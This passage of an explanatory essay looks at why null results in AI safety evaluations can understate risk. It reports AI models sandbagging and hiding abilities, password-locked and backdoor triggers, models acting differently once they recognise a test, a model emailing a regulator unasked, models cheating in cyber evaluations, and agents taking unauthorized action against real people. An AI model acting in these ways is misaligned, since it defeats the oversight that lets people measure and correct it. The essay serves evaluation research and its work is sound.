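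Fine-tuning of this kind is best compared to the viral outgrowth assay, which stimulates resting cells but does not put virus into them. Likewise, 51 examples probably teach a model little about weapons, so most of the knowledge that appears afterwards must have been there already. Training a model on a large specialist collection would be more like adding virus to the tube, because success afterwards would not prove that the original model had the ability. That success would still be relevant to the risk if attackers could do the same training, as they can with an open model.

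### Correct answers marked wrong

Even if a model succeeds, the evaluation can record a failure. If the model succeeds with probability p and the grader accepts a share s of the successes, the test finds success with probability p·s. After n failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound is therefore

p ≈ 3/(n·s)

A grader that rejects half of all correct answers doubles the bound, but only if the rejections are random. If the grader always rejects a certain kind of correct answer, more trials will not reveal answers of that kind.

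As a shortcut, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one exact sentence, so a sentence with the same information in a different order did not count. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled whole answers and searched each one for a key term. The forecasts remained accurate, and correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which the riskiest query would work more than half the time. Searching for a key term catches more real successes, but it can also count an otherwise useless answer that mentions the term.

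SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, had a related fault in the software tests that grade models' solutions. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that OpenAI audited part of the set and found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions. The tests come from the code change that originally fixed each problem, so they can depend on details missing from the problem description. A model can therefore fail because it fixed the problem in a different way. HIV primers designed around a reference strain can miss other strains for much the same reason.

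The audit also found an error in the other direction. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which could make them look more skilled than they were. The two errors do not reliably cancel out, and readers cannot tell from a single score which is larger.

Human answer keys can be wrong too, particularly for very hard problems. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model solves at least 25 of 50 research calculations. The model solves 26, but the answer key is wrong on two of those, so the graders record 24 and the developer releases the model without the safeguards. Evaluators can look for such errors by rechecking the answers they rejected. They should also recheck some of the answers they accepted, because rechecking only the rejected ones can raise a score but never lower it.

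Consistent mistakes by AI graders can be especially hard to notice. Williams and colleagues used the same graders for their forecasts and for the real conversations. This made the comparison fair, but any misbehavior the graders always missed would be absent from both counts, so the forecast would look accurate even though both numbers were too low. For some kinds of deception, the graders relied on the model's written reasoning, so they could also miss cases if a future model's reasoning became less open.

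### What a positive control looks like for AI

Models with planted behaviors, such as those in AuditBench, can serve as positive controls, and so can a version of a model with its refusals removed. If a test detects dangerous knowledge in that version, its questions and grader work, and a low score for the normal version more likely reflects refusal than ignorance.

Evaluators can check a grader on its own by giving it answers they know are correct. These should include solutions that differ from the official one. The official solution will almost always pass, because the people who wrote the tests could refer to it as they worked.

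Past incidents can also serve as controls. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI discovered it without the replay method. When Williams and colleagues later applied their automated search to a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found the behavior. They call this limited evidence because it involves only one, fairly common behavior. Calculator hacking is comparable to the cobas control with a lot of virus, not the one with very little. To test their stated limit of one in 35,000, the researchers could plant ten examples of an unfamiliar misbehavior among 700,000 conversations and see whether the search finds them.

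Developers almost never publish results from such controls, as Kaur noted. A control's results also apply only to the setup tested, and many papers do not describe their setup well enough to compare. Gringras and Salahshoor examined academic evaluations of language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Among full-text papers on models that can reason step by step before answering, only 21% stated whether that feature was on, and just 18% of all full-text papers gave the test date.

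## Experiments on AI models: behavior that appears only under certain conditions

A conditional behavior appears only when the input or setting has a certain feature. If a test never includes that feature, it will show a rate of exactly zero, no matter how many prompts it uses. A larger test is more likely to catch a rare behavior, which has a small chance of appearing on many prompts.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and never otherwise. The phrase appears in 1% of real prompts but in none of an evaluator's 10,000 test prompts. The evaluator sees no harmful answers, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on their rate. The rate in real use is 1%, about 33 times the bound. Adding 100,000 test prompts of the same kind would lower the bound without changing the real rate. A random sample of 300 real prompts would have had a 95%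 chance of including the phrase.

If a share w of the test prompts and a share u of the real ones contain the phrase, a clean run of n prompts puts the upper bound on the rate in use at about

3·u/(n·w)

With ten trigger prompts among the 10,000, that bound would be about 0.3%. With none, w is zero and there is no bound. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate w and would report 0.03% in both cases.

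### Test prompts unlike real ones

The simplest reason a test lacks the trigger for a behavior is that its prompts leave out part of real use. Kaur found that benchmark prompts resemble one another more than they resemble real user queries. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because ordinary queries cover so many subjects that they probably don't resemble one another much either. On two other measures, the benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries, so real use was not especially different by those measures.

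An average similarity score can't rule out a missing trigger. In the example above, the test set could match real use in all but one prompt in 100, and the score would barely change.

Williams and colleagues measured how much less accurate forecasts of misbehavior become when the test conversations are less representative. Besides recent ChatGPT conversations, they replayed 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three newer models. Forecasts based on recent conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, and those based on WildChat by 2.44. The difference is modest, probably because most of the misbehavior they counted depends on conditions that were already common in 2023. They warn that new tools and features can create risks that do not appear when old conversations are replayed.

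### Models trained to respond to a trigger

Researchers also train models to behave a certain way only under a known condition, so that they can check whether a test finds the behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of deceptive behavior that persisted through later safety training. In another 2024 experiment, described by Mahran (2026) in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. There are about 209 billion possible eight-letter passwords, so an evaluator would almost never find the right one by chance.

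Later experiments used signs of testing as the trigger, and every evaluation contains such signs. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to behave differently when it recognized a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints more often in test-like settings than in ordinary ones. Type hints are harmless notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects, so researchers can count them safely.

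Models that reason in writing sometimes remark that they seem to be in a test. Montoya and colleagues resampled their main model's reasoning until they could detect no such remarks, but the model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in the test-like settings. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points. Finding no remarks about tests in a model's reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model treats the test like real use.

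These experiments show that conditional behavior can exist and can outlast attempts to remove it. They don't show how often ordinary training produces it.

### How often models recognize a test

Models without a planted trigger can often recognize a test too, meaning only that their answers or internal activity differ between tests and real use. This doesn't require awareness in the human sense.

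*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations, using questions such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model scored higher than the older ones tested.

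These scores depend on which transcripts and questions researchers use. All of the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more real, so a different source of real transcripts can change the ranking. Asking every model the same questions, instead of the ones that work best for each, lowered scores by up to 8 points.

Models may also recognize tests largely by their format. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) controlled for the layout of the prompts, the best open model scored only 62%, and one that had scored 68% fell to 51%. A model that recognizes tests only by their layout can still act differently in them, but evaluators could fix that by changing the layout.

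Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation between tests and real conversations when they looked at the tests OpenAI uses. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 labeled 98.9% to 100% of runs as tests in every group of traditional evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

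In the worst case, a model would misbehave only in conversations that it would label as real. By those figures, it would misbehave at no more than 1.1% of its opportunities in tests and 94.6% in real use, so the tests would understate the rate by a factor of at least 86. But GPT-5.2 recognized the tests when researchers asked it to. Unprompted, it reasoned that it was in an alignment test in only 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

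### Whether recognition changes the results

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research, reports that removing signs of test recognition increased covert harmful behavior and adding them reduced it. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what the models did. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model makes such remarks significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

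Part of the disagreement may come from treating all recognition of a test as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the remarks of one open model, Qwen3-32B, by what the model thought was being tested. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits. If both kinds of remark are common, their effects can cancel out in an average.

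Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, presenting a request as hypothetical turned refusals into compliance about twice as often as it turned compliance into refusals.

A test may find no dangerous behavior because the model recognized the test and behaved better, and evaluators often can't tell whether that happened. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule this out as a partial explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model mentioned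 being in a test so often. Models can also underperform deliberately, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected in adversarial tests.

### A proof that tests give no upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argued that evaluations set only lower bounds because nobody can tell whether the testers tried hard enough. In an October 2026 paper, Mahran reached a similar conclusion from the limits of the evaluator. The paper describes the evaluator and the model by which inputs each can tell apart, and calls the resulting grouping of indistinguishable inputs a *partition*.

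In Mahran's worked example, the inputs are 20 solutions to math problems. Each ends in a digit from 0 to 9 and has either valid or flawed reasoning. An evaluator who reads only the final digit sorts them into ten groups. Now consider two models:

- One also checks the reasoning. It can reply as if it didn't, and its replies will then be identical to those of a model that can't check reasoning at all.
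- The other misreads every 8 as a 3. It must give the same reply to both, so it gets at least one wrong, and a test that includes both will expose it.

Mahran proves that this holds in general. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a weaker model, while a model that misses one of those distinctions will fail a thorough enough test. If a second evaluator read the reasoning and the concealing model kept replying as before, it would fail on the flawed solutions, but so would a model that can't check reasoning. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behavior alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated.

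The proof assumes that a reply depends only on the current input and that the model either fully distinguishes two inputs or can't distinguish them at all. To conceal an ability perfectly, the model must also correctly predict how the weaker model would reply. Mahran proves that the necessary replies exist but doesn't show that any real model can work them out or would use them. Because the claim is this limited, it is hard to dispute, but a developer can't use it to judge how much to worry.

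That depends on how likely concealment is. Let h be the chance that a capable model hides the ability perfectly, and q the chance that a capable model which doesn't hide it succeeds on one trial. The chance that a capable model fails all n independent trials is

h + (1 − h)·(1 − q)^n

A larger test shrinks only the second term, as with mismatched primers. If h is 5%, no amount of testing can reduce the odds that the model is capable by more than a factor of 20. Someone who began with even odds would still see an almost 5% chance that the model has the ability. If h is one in a million, the theorem makes almost no practical difference. Nobody has a good estimate of h, and it probably differs between models and between abilities.

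### Changing the model or looking inside it

Mahran's result covers a fixed model that evaluators observe only through its replies, not one they can retrain. Retraining has worked well on planted triggers. Mahran reports that Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered a password-locked ability by fine-tuning the model on a few good demonstrations. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues found that better prompts were enough to unlock answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning overcame one type of lock on a coding task.

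Adding random noise to a model's weights can also reveal a password lock. When Tice and colleagues did this to two password-locked models, the models' scores rose without the password and barely changed with it. Noise should normally make a model worse, so a rising score is a warning sign that the model may be hiding capabilities.

In all these cases, researchers installed the lock themselves, and it probably involved only a small part of the model. A tendency that developed throughout training might be harder to remove. Evaluators also have to train the model on the ability they are worried about, because general safety training did not remove the deceptive behavior that Hubinger and colleagues studied.

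Researchers can also measure the model's internal activity with a *probe*, a simple formula that converts the activity into a score. Heidari and colleagues built one from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. It separated test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six open models they studied, scoring above 70% on the scale used by Li and colleagues. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar separation in Llama-3.3-70B.

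However, the probe's scores hardly matched what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test recognition. The correlation between the probe's scores and the text was never above 0.19, and in most models it was no better than with a random probe. A probe can therefore show that a model distinguishes tests from real use without showing which answers this affected. Mahran adds that a difference may exist even when a probe finds none, because the probe may give the same score to two different internal states.

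Changing the internal activity is more promising. Hua and colleagues did this to make their trained model act in a test as it did with real users. If that worked on ordinary models, evaluators could rerun a test while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, then compare the results. But the clearest success so far is on a model with a planted trigger, and outside evaluators often have no access to a model's internals.

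### More realistic tests

A model can behave differently in tests only if it can tell them from real use, so evaluators can also try to make tests more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried this with automated audits, in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. A copy of the tested model criticizes each step of the scenario, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the most realistic version. They then showed the tested model a finished audit next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, it would choose the audit half of the time.

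| Tested model | Chose the standard audit | Chose the revised audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The revised audits were more realistic for every model but still far from 50%. They also changed which behavior appeared. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests in the standard audits but went along with harm that the revised audits placed inside routine work.

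In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it had evidence of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. The revised, more realistic audits never produced that combination, so the behavior did not appear, even though the model was the same. Realistic tests can therefore miss a behavior whose trigger is unusual, and evaluators need some artificial scenarios to cover emergencies.

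Williams and colleagues came closer to 50% by starting from real coding sessions of OpenAI employees. One model continued each session while another simulated the tools. An AI judge then saw the real and the simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5% once the model simulating the tools could use the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. Realism was easier to achieve here than in the audits, because both continuations began from the same real session. The method also requires private data, and past sessions contain only the triggers that have already come up.

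### A virus does not recognize the assay

A test that leaves out the trigger can miss an AI model's conditional behavior, much as an HIV assay can miss a strain that its primers don't fit, and a plasma test can miss a reservoir of infected cells that aren't producing virus. In each case, a negative result sets a limit only for the strains or conditions that the test covers.

The comparison between HIV assays and AI tests fails when a second test is added. A strain that one assay misses is no more likely to be missed by another that targets a different gene. If each assay misses 5% of strains for unrelated reasons, both miss only 0.25%. Two AI tests that each miss 5% of dangerous models may miss the same 5%, if those are the models that recognize tests. A second AI test helps only to the extent that it lacks the cues that let models recognize the first, or doesn't depend on the model's behavior.

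A virus also can't hold back during a test. A model can, and the miss rate from a cooperative control is then too low.

Success at a task in a test proves that the model can do it, whether or not the model recognized the test. Misconduct in a test is weaker evidence of what the model will do once deployed, because the model may have acted on signs that nothing was at stake.

Following released models in use, as researchers followed the couples, also remains informative, because it covers triggers that no evaluator had thought of.

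## Published AI evaluations: how null results are reported and how they have held up

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document that describes its tests and conclusions. Some developers also publish risk reports that cover several models. The null results in these documents are mostly judgments that a model does not cross a threshold. Staff make these judgments by weighing test scores, expert opinions and comparisons with earlier models.

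### New biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, the company says a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic judged, with varying confidence, that Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 all fell short of CB-2. In June, it called the Mythos 5 judgment "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it held the judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

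Part of the evidence for Mythos 5.2 comes from an exercise in which people worked with the model on two scenarios, presumably harmless stand-ins for weapons work. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare earths. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the card:

- No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility.
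- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5.
- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 and 14 stated that they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.

The low feasibility scores support the null result, while the other two figures show that the model saved people a lot of time. Anthropic attributes the low scores to the model's poor judgment, such as overestimating how new a small variation on existing work was. But the teams also reported problems with the product and its tools that were not necessarily caused by the model, and fixing them could raise the scores without changing the model.

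The sample was also small. If all 16 participants in a scenario had worked alone and none had produced a highly feasible plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%. They worked in teams, so there were fewer independent trials. With eight pairs, that upper limit would be 31%.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher score would have changed Anthropic's conclusion. Without that number, nobody can calculate how far below the threshold the model scored, since a score of 3 is far below a threshold of 8 but close to a threshold of 4.

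*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 finding, also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but criticizes the evidence. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspect poor elicitation in an automated test on designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. At the wages they cite, $150 to $250 an hour, the ratio would be 6 to 15, not counting the processor.

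They found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check the finding, although it had done so for other risks. Their agreement is therefore based on the published evidence, without a second test.

Despite the null result, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the version of the model for general use, with the same biological safeguards as an earlier Fable model. A false negative on CB-2 would therefore do less damage than under a rule that required safeguards only for models that reach the threshold.

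### Twice the speed of research

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses it when capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause.

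In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. Its public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that statement with a private version of the same risk report, which Anthropic showed to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

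An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 is like a viral load of 49 against a threshold of 50. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but did not mention that the measurement was too imprecise to show whether the true value was above or below the threshold. METR's later estimate shows how imprecise such figures are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR put the acceleration at roughly 2, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

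METR reached that figure after studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees over 11 weeks. It also reconsidered Anthropic's August conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The estimate of two describes a later period, so it does not prove that Anthropic was wrong about July.

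Outsiders cannot settle from the published evidence whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's finding. Anthropic wrote in a share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

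METR had also objected to an earlier report. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low" for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating. An inadequately supported null result can still be correct, but readers have less reason to rely on it.

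Anthropic's tests have also become less useful for this purpose. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's best task-based evaluations have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Amplicor, the early viral load test, had a similar upper limit and could not measure above 750,000 copies/ml. Once a test saturates, evaluators need harder tasks or other evidence to show that a model is below a threshold.

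The answer also depends on which threshold evaluators use. Before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could *fully* automate AI research. METR based this on access to the model and some information from Anthropic. Full automation is a much higher threshold than a doubling of speed, so the finding is compatible with METR's later estimate.

### "We cannot rule out"

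OpenAI took a different approach to an uncertain result. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

While OpenAI was still developing its Astra model, it wrote that preliminary results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". It then expanded the testing of its safeguards and security controls to match what a model at that level would require.

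This applies Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's recommendation that a model be treated as dangerous until evidence shows otherwise, so an inconclusive test leads to more protection. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating, so its earlier caution seems to have been justified.

### Audits of published results

Few published results contain enough information to calculate what they rule out. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models, in what Kaur calls a preliminary review, and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, though developers must already have these numbers. None of the disclosures reported how similar the answers to related prompts were, which determines how many independent trials a test contains. Gringras and Salahshoor found similar gaps in their audit of academic papers.

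McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard, which they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and other organizations. It covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge, though they think it would be easy to extend to other subjects. Several of its questions bear directly on null results:

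- What score would rule the dangerous capability in or out?
- Which version of the model did the testers use, and which safeguards were active?
- How did they try to draw out the capability?
- How many times did they run the test, and how uncertain is the score?
- What evidence would show that the conclusion is wrong?
- Did anyone disagree about what the results meant?

Several of these questions respond to gaps in published reports. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some developers publish scores only for models with safeguards active, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. They also note that OpenAI changed a published biology test from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. The change may have improved the test, but readers need to know about it to compare scores.

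STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could answer every question fully about a test that was too small or too easy. The standard still helps because readers could then see those faults.

### The hardest cyber range

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16 steps. A report that counted only completed attacks would have recorded a null result for Opus 4.6, even though it could do half of the steps.

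AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted way in, so a model has to find a weakness the designers did not intend to leave.

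Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but two newer OpenAI models succeeded every time they finished.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

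Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less certain because it leaves out unfinished runs, some of which might have failed. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions should be harder to misuse for such an attack. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The error makes it harder to say how the models would do against a real company, but it matters less for comparing the models, provided GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access.

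The times in the table also show that AISI could easily have recorded a null result. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes took 42.6 hours or more, so a 24-hour limit per run would have turned all of those into failures.

A success can also mislead, because the model may have found a shortcut in the test without using the skill the test was meant to measure. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model succeeded before they count the result.

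### Old models, new models and new evidence

A later result can differ from a null result because the earlier test missed a capability, which is a false negative, or because the later model is more capable. The Zero Energy results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could therefore both be accurate.

| Earlier result | Later result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of software flaw | 71% at the first attempt | Tools and working procedure |
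| Anthropic reported its summer 2026 models as below a twofold acceleration | METR found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold | Access to evidence |
| No model had completed Cooling Tower, an AISI range | Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts | Version of the model |
| Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones | Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts | Model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra solved it in every finished run | Model |

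GPT-4 Turbo is the clearest case of a test that understated what a model could do. Anthropic's case is less clear, because METR showed only that the evidence did not rule out that the models had crossed the threshold.

New versions under an old name fall somewhere in between. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten. That difference could be luck. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of an improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

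These cases cannot show how often null results fail. People retest the models they are worried about and publish the surprising results, so many unchallenged null results are missing from the table.

A safety conclusion can also change without any new test of the model's abilities. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier it uses to screen for dangerous requests had a gap that went unnoticed for 11 months. According to the commentary on its risk report, Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. That assessment had depended on the safeguard as well as the model.

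### Null results that have held

A null result from the security company Irregular held up after a stronger model arrived. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, models try to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates of two models at four levels of difficulty.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
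| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The two zeros are stronger evidence if there were more Elite challenges. If there were only five, a model with a 17% chance of solving each would fail all of them 39% of the time, while a model with a 39% chance would do so 8% of the time. The second zero is therefore better evidence that Elite challenges are harder. The labels alone do not establish this, because GPT-5.6 Sol's scores barely differ between the first three levels.

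GPT-6 Astra's failure on the Elite challenges is consistent with its success on Zero Energy because the two evaluations tested different abilities. Irregular tested whether the model could find new flaws in real products, which is close to the first of OpenAI's two routes to the Critical level. AISI tested whether it could carry out a complete attack on a defended network, which is closer to the second. A model can reach the Critical level by either route, so a null result on one does not show that the model is below that level.

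The CB-2 findings have also held so far, in that nobody has publicly shown that any of the models crossed the threshold. But both outside reviewers who agreed with Anthropic were reviewing Anthropic's evidence. Mowshowitz also doubts that the current method would detect the change before a model crosses the threshold.

### What human trials can detect

Human uplift studies provide the evidence closest to actual harm. In a typical study, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with an AI model or with ordinary resources such as internet search. The difference in success between the groups is the uplift. McCaslin and colleagues cite a controlled trial on acquiring and planning bioweapons that Anthropic published in its Claude 4 report. They consider such trials valuable, but less so when outsiders cannot examine the method.

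The Mythos 5.2 exercise provides weaker evidence of uplift than a randomized trial would, because participants and graders estimated what people could do without the model, which a trial would have measured. People who have just finished a hard task with a tool may overestimate how much they needed it.

Randomized trials need many participants to support a null result. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task without AI. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, at the usual 5% false-positive rate.

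| Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 60 |
| 20% | about 200 |

With 16 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect an effect only if the model raised the success rate from 10% to roughly 50% or more. It would usually miss an increase from 10% to 20%, even though that would double the number of people able to do the task. A report of "no significant uplift" should therefore include the largest uplift that the data do not rule out.

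Even a large trial measures success at a task, not harm. Researchers chose that task because they believe it is an obstacle to building a weapon, though they could be wrong. The cutoff of 200 copies/ml for HIV transmission has better support because researchers counted infections among couples. Anthropic's factor of two has no comparable evidence, since no one can observe what follows until a company reaches that speed.

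### What a null report should contain

Kaur offers a 22-entry template for reporting a null result. The entries include the number of trials and failures, the size of effect the test could detect, and the strongest claim the design supports. Developers would also report how often the procedure succeeded on a positive control, which is not an item on STREAM's summary checklist. For harms too rare for any feasible test to detect, they would have to name the other evidence they rely on.

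A useful report on a hacking test could be quite short. This one has invented numbers:

> The model failed all 300 independent attempts at the task, each with safeguards off and a limit of 50 million tokens. A model known to have the skill succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts with the same setup. With these tools and this token limit, the tested model's success rate is probably below 1%. We would have added safeguards if the rate had reached 5%. We have not tested whether the model recognizes this task as a test or whether better tools would change the result.

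A reader could use this report to calculate the bound, see the margin and decide whether attackers might have better tools. They could do none of this from the statement "The model did not demonstrate the capability" alone.

Kaur also wants developers to register their thresholds and methods before testing. If a developer chooses the threshold after seeing the score, almost any model can pass. Independent organizations would keep some test questions private so that developers could not train models on them, and would check whether the test was adequate for the claim.

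### The cost of better evidence

The computing cost of automated tests is often modest. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 299 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $50,000. If all 299 failed, that would put the model's success rate below 1%. Failed runs might cost more, since a model that never succeeds keeps working until it reaches its limit. But building the range took five months, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it within days.

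Tests with human experts are much harder to enlarge. Running the 16-hour Mythos 5.2 exercise with 299 independent participants would take almost 4,800 hours, not counting the time to grade the reports. There may not be enough suitable experts, particularly for a threshold that concerns rare expertise.

Testing time before release is also short. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes have as little as five days. In five days, they can run many automated attempts in parallel, but they cannot complete a large trial with people and have little time to investigate a strange result.

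Thorough testing carries its own risks. To find out what a model can do, evaluators switch off its safeguards and give it realistic tools. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. More realistic tests therefore need better containment, which takes more time and money.

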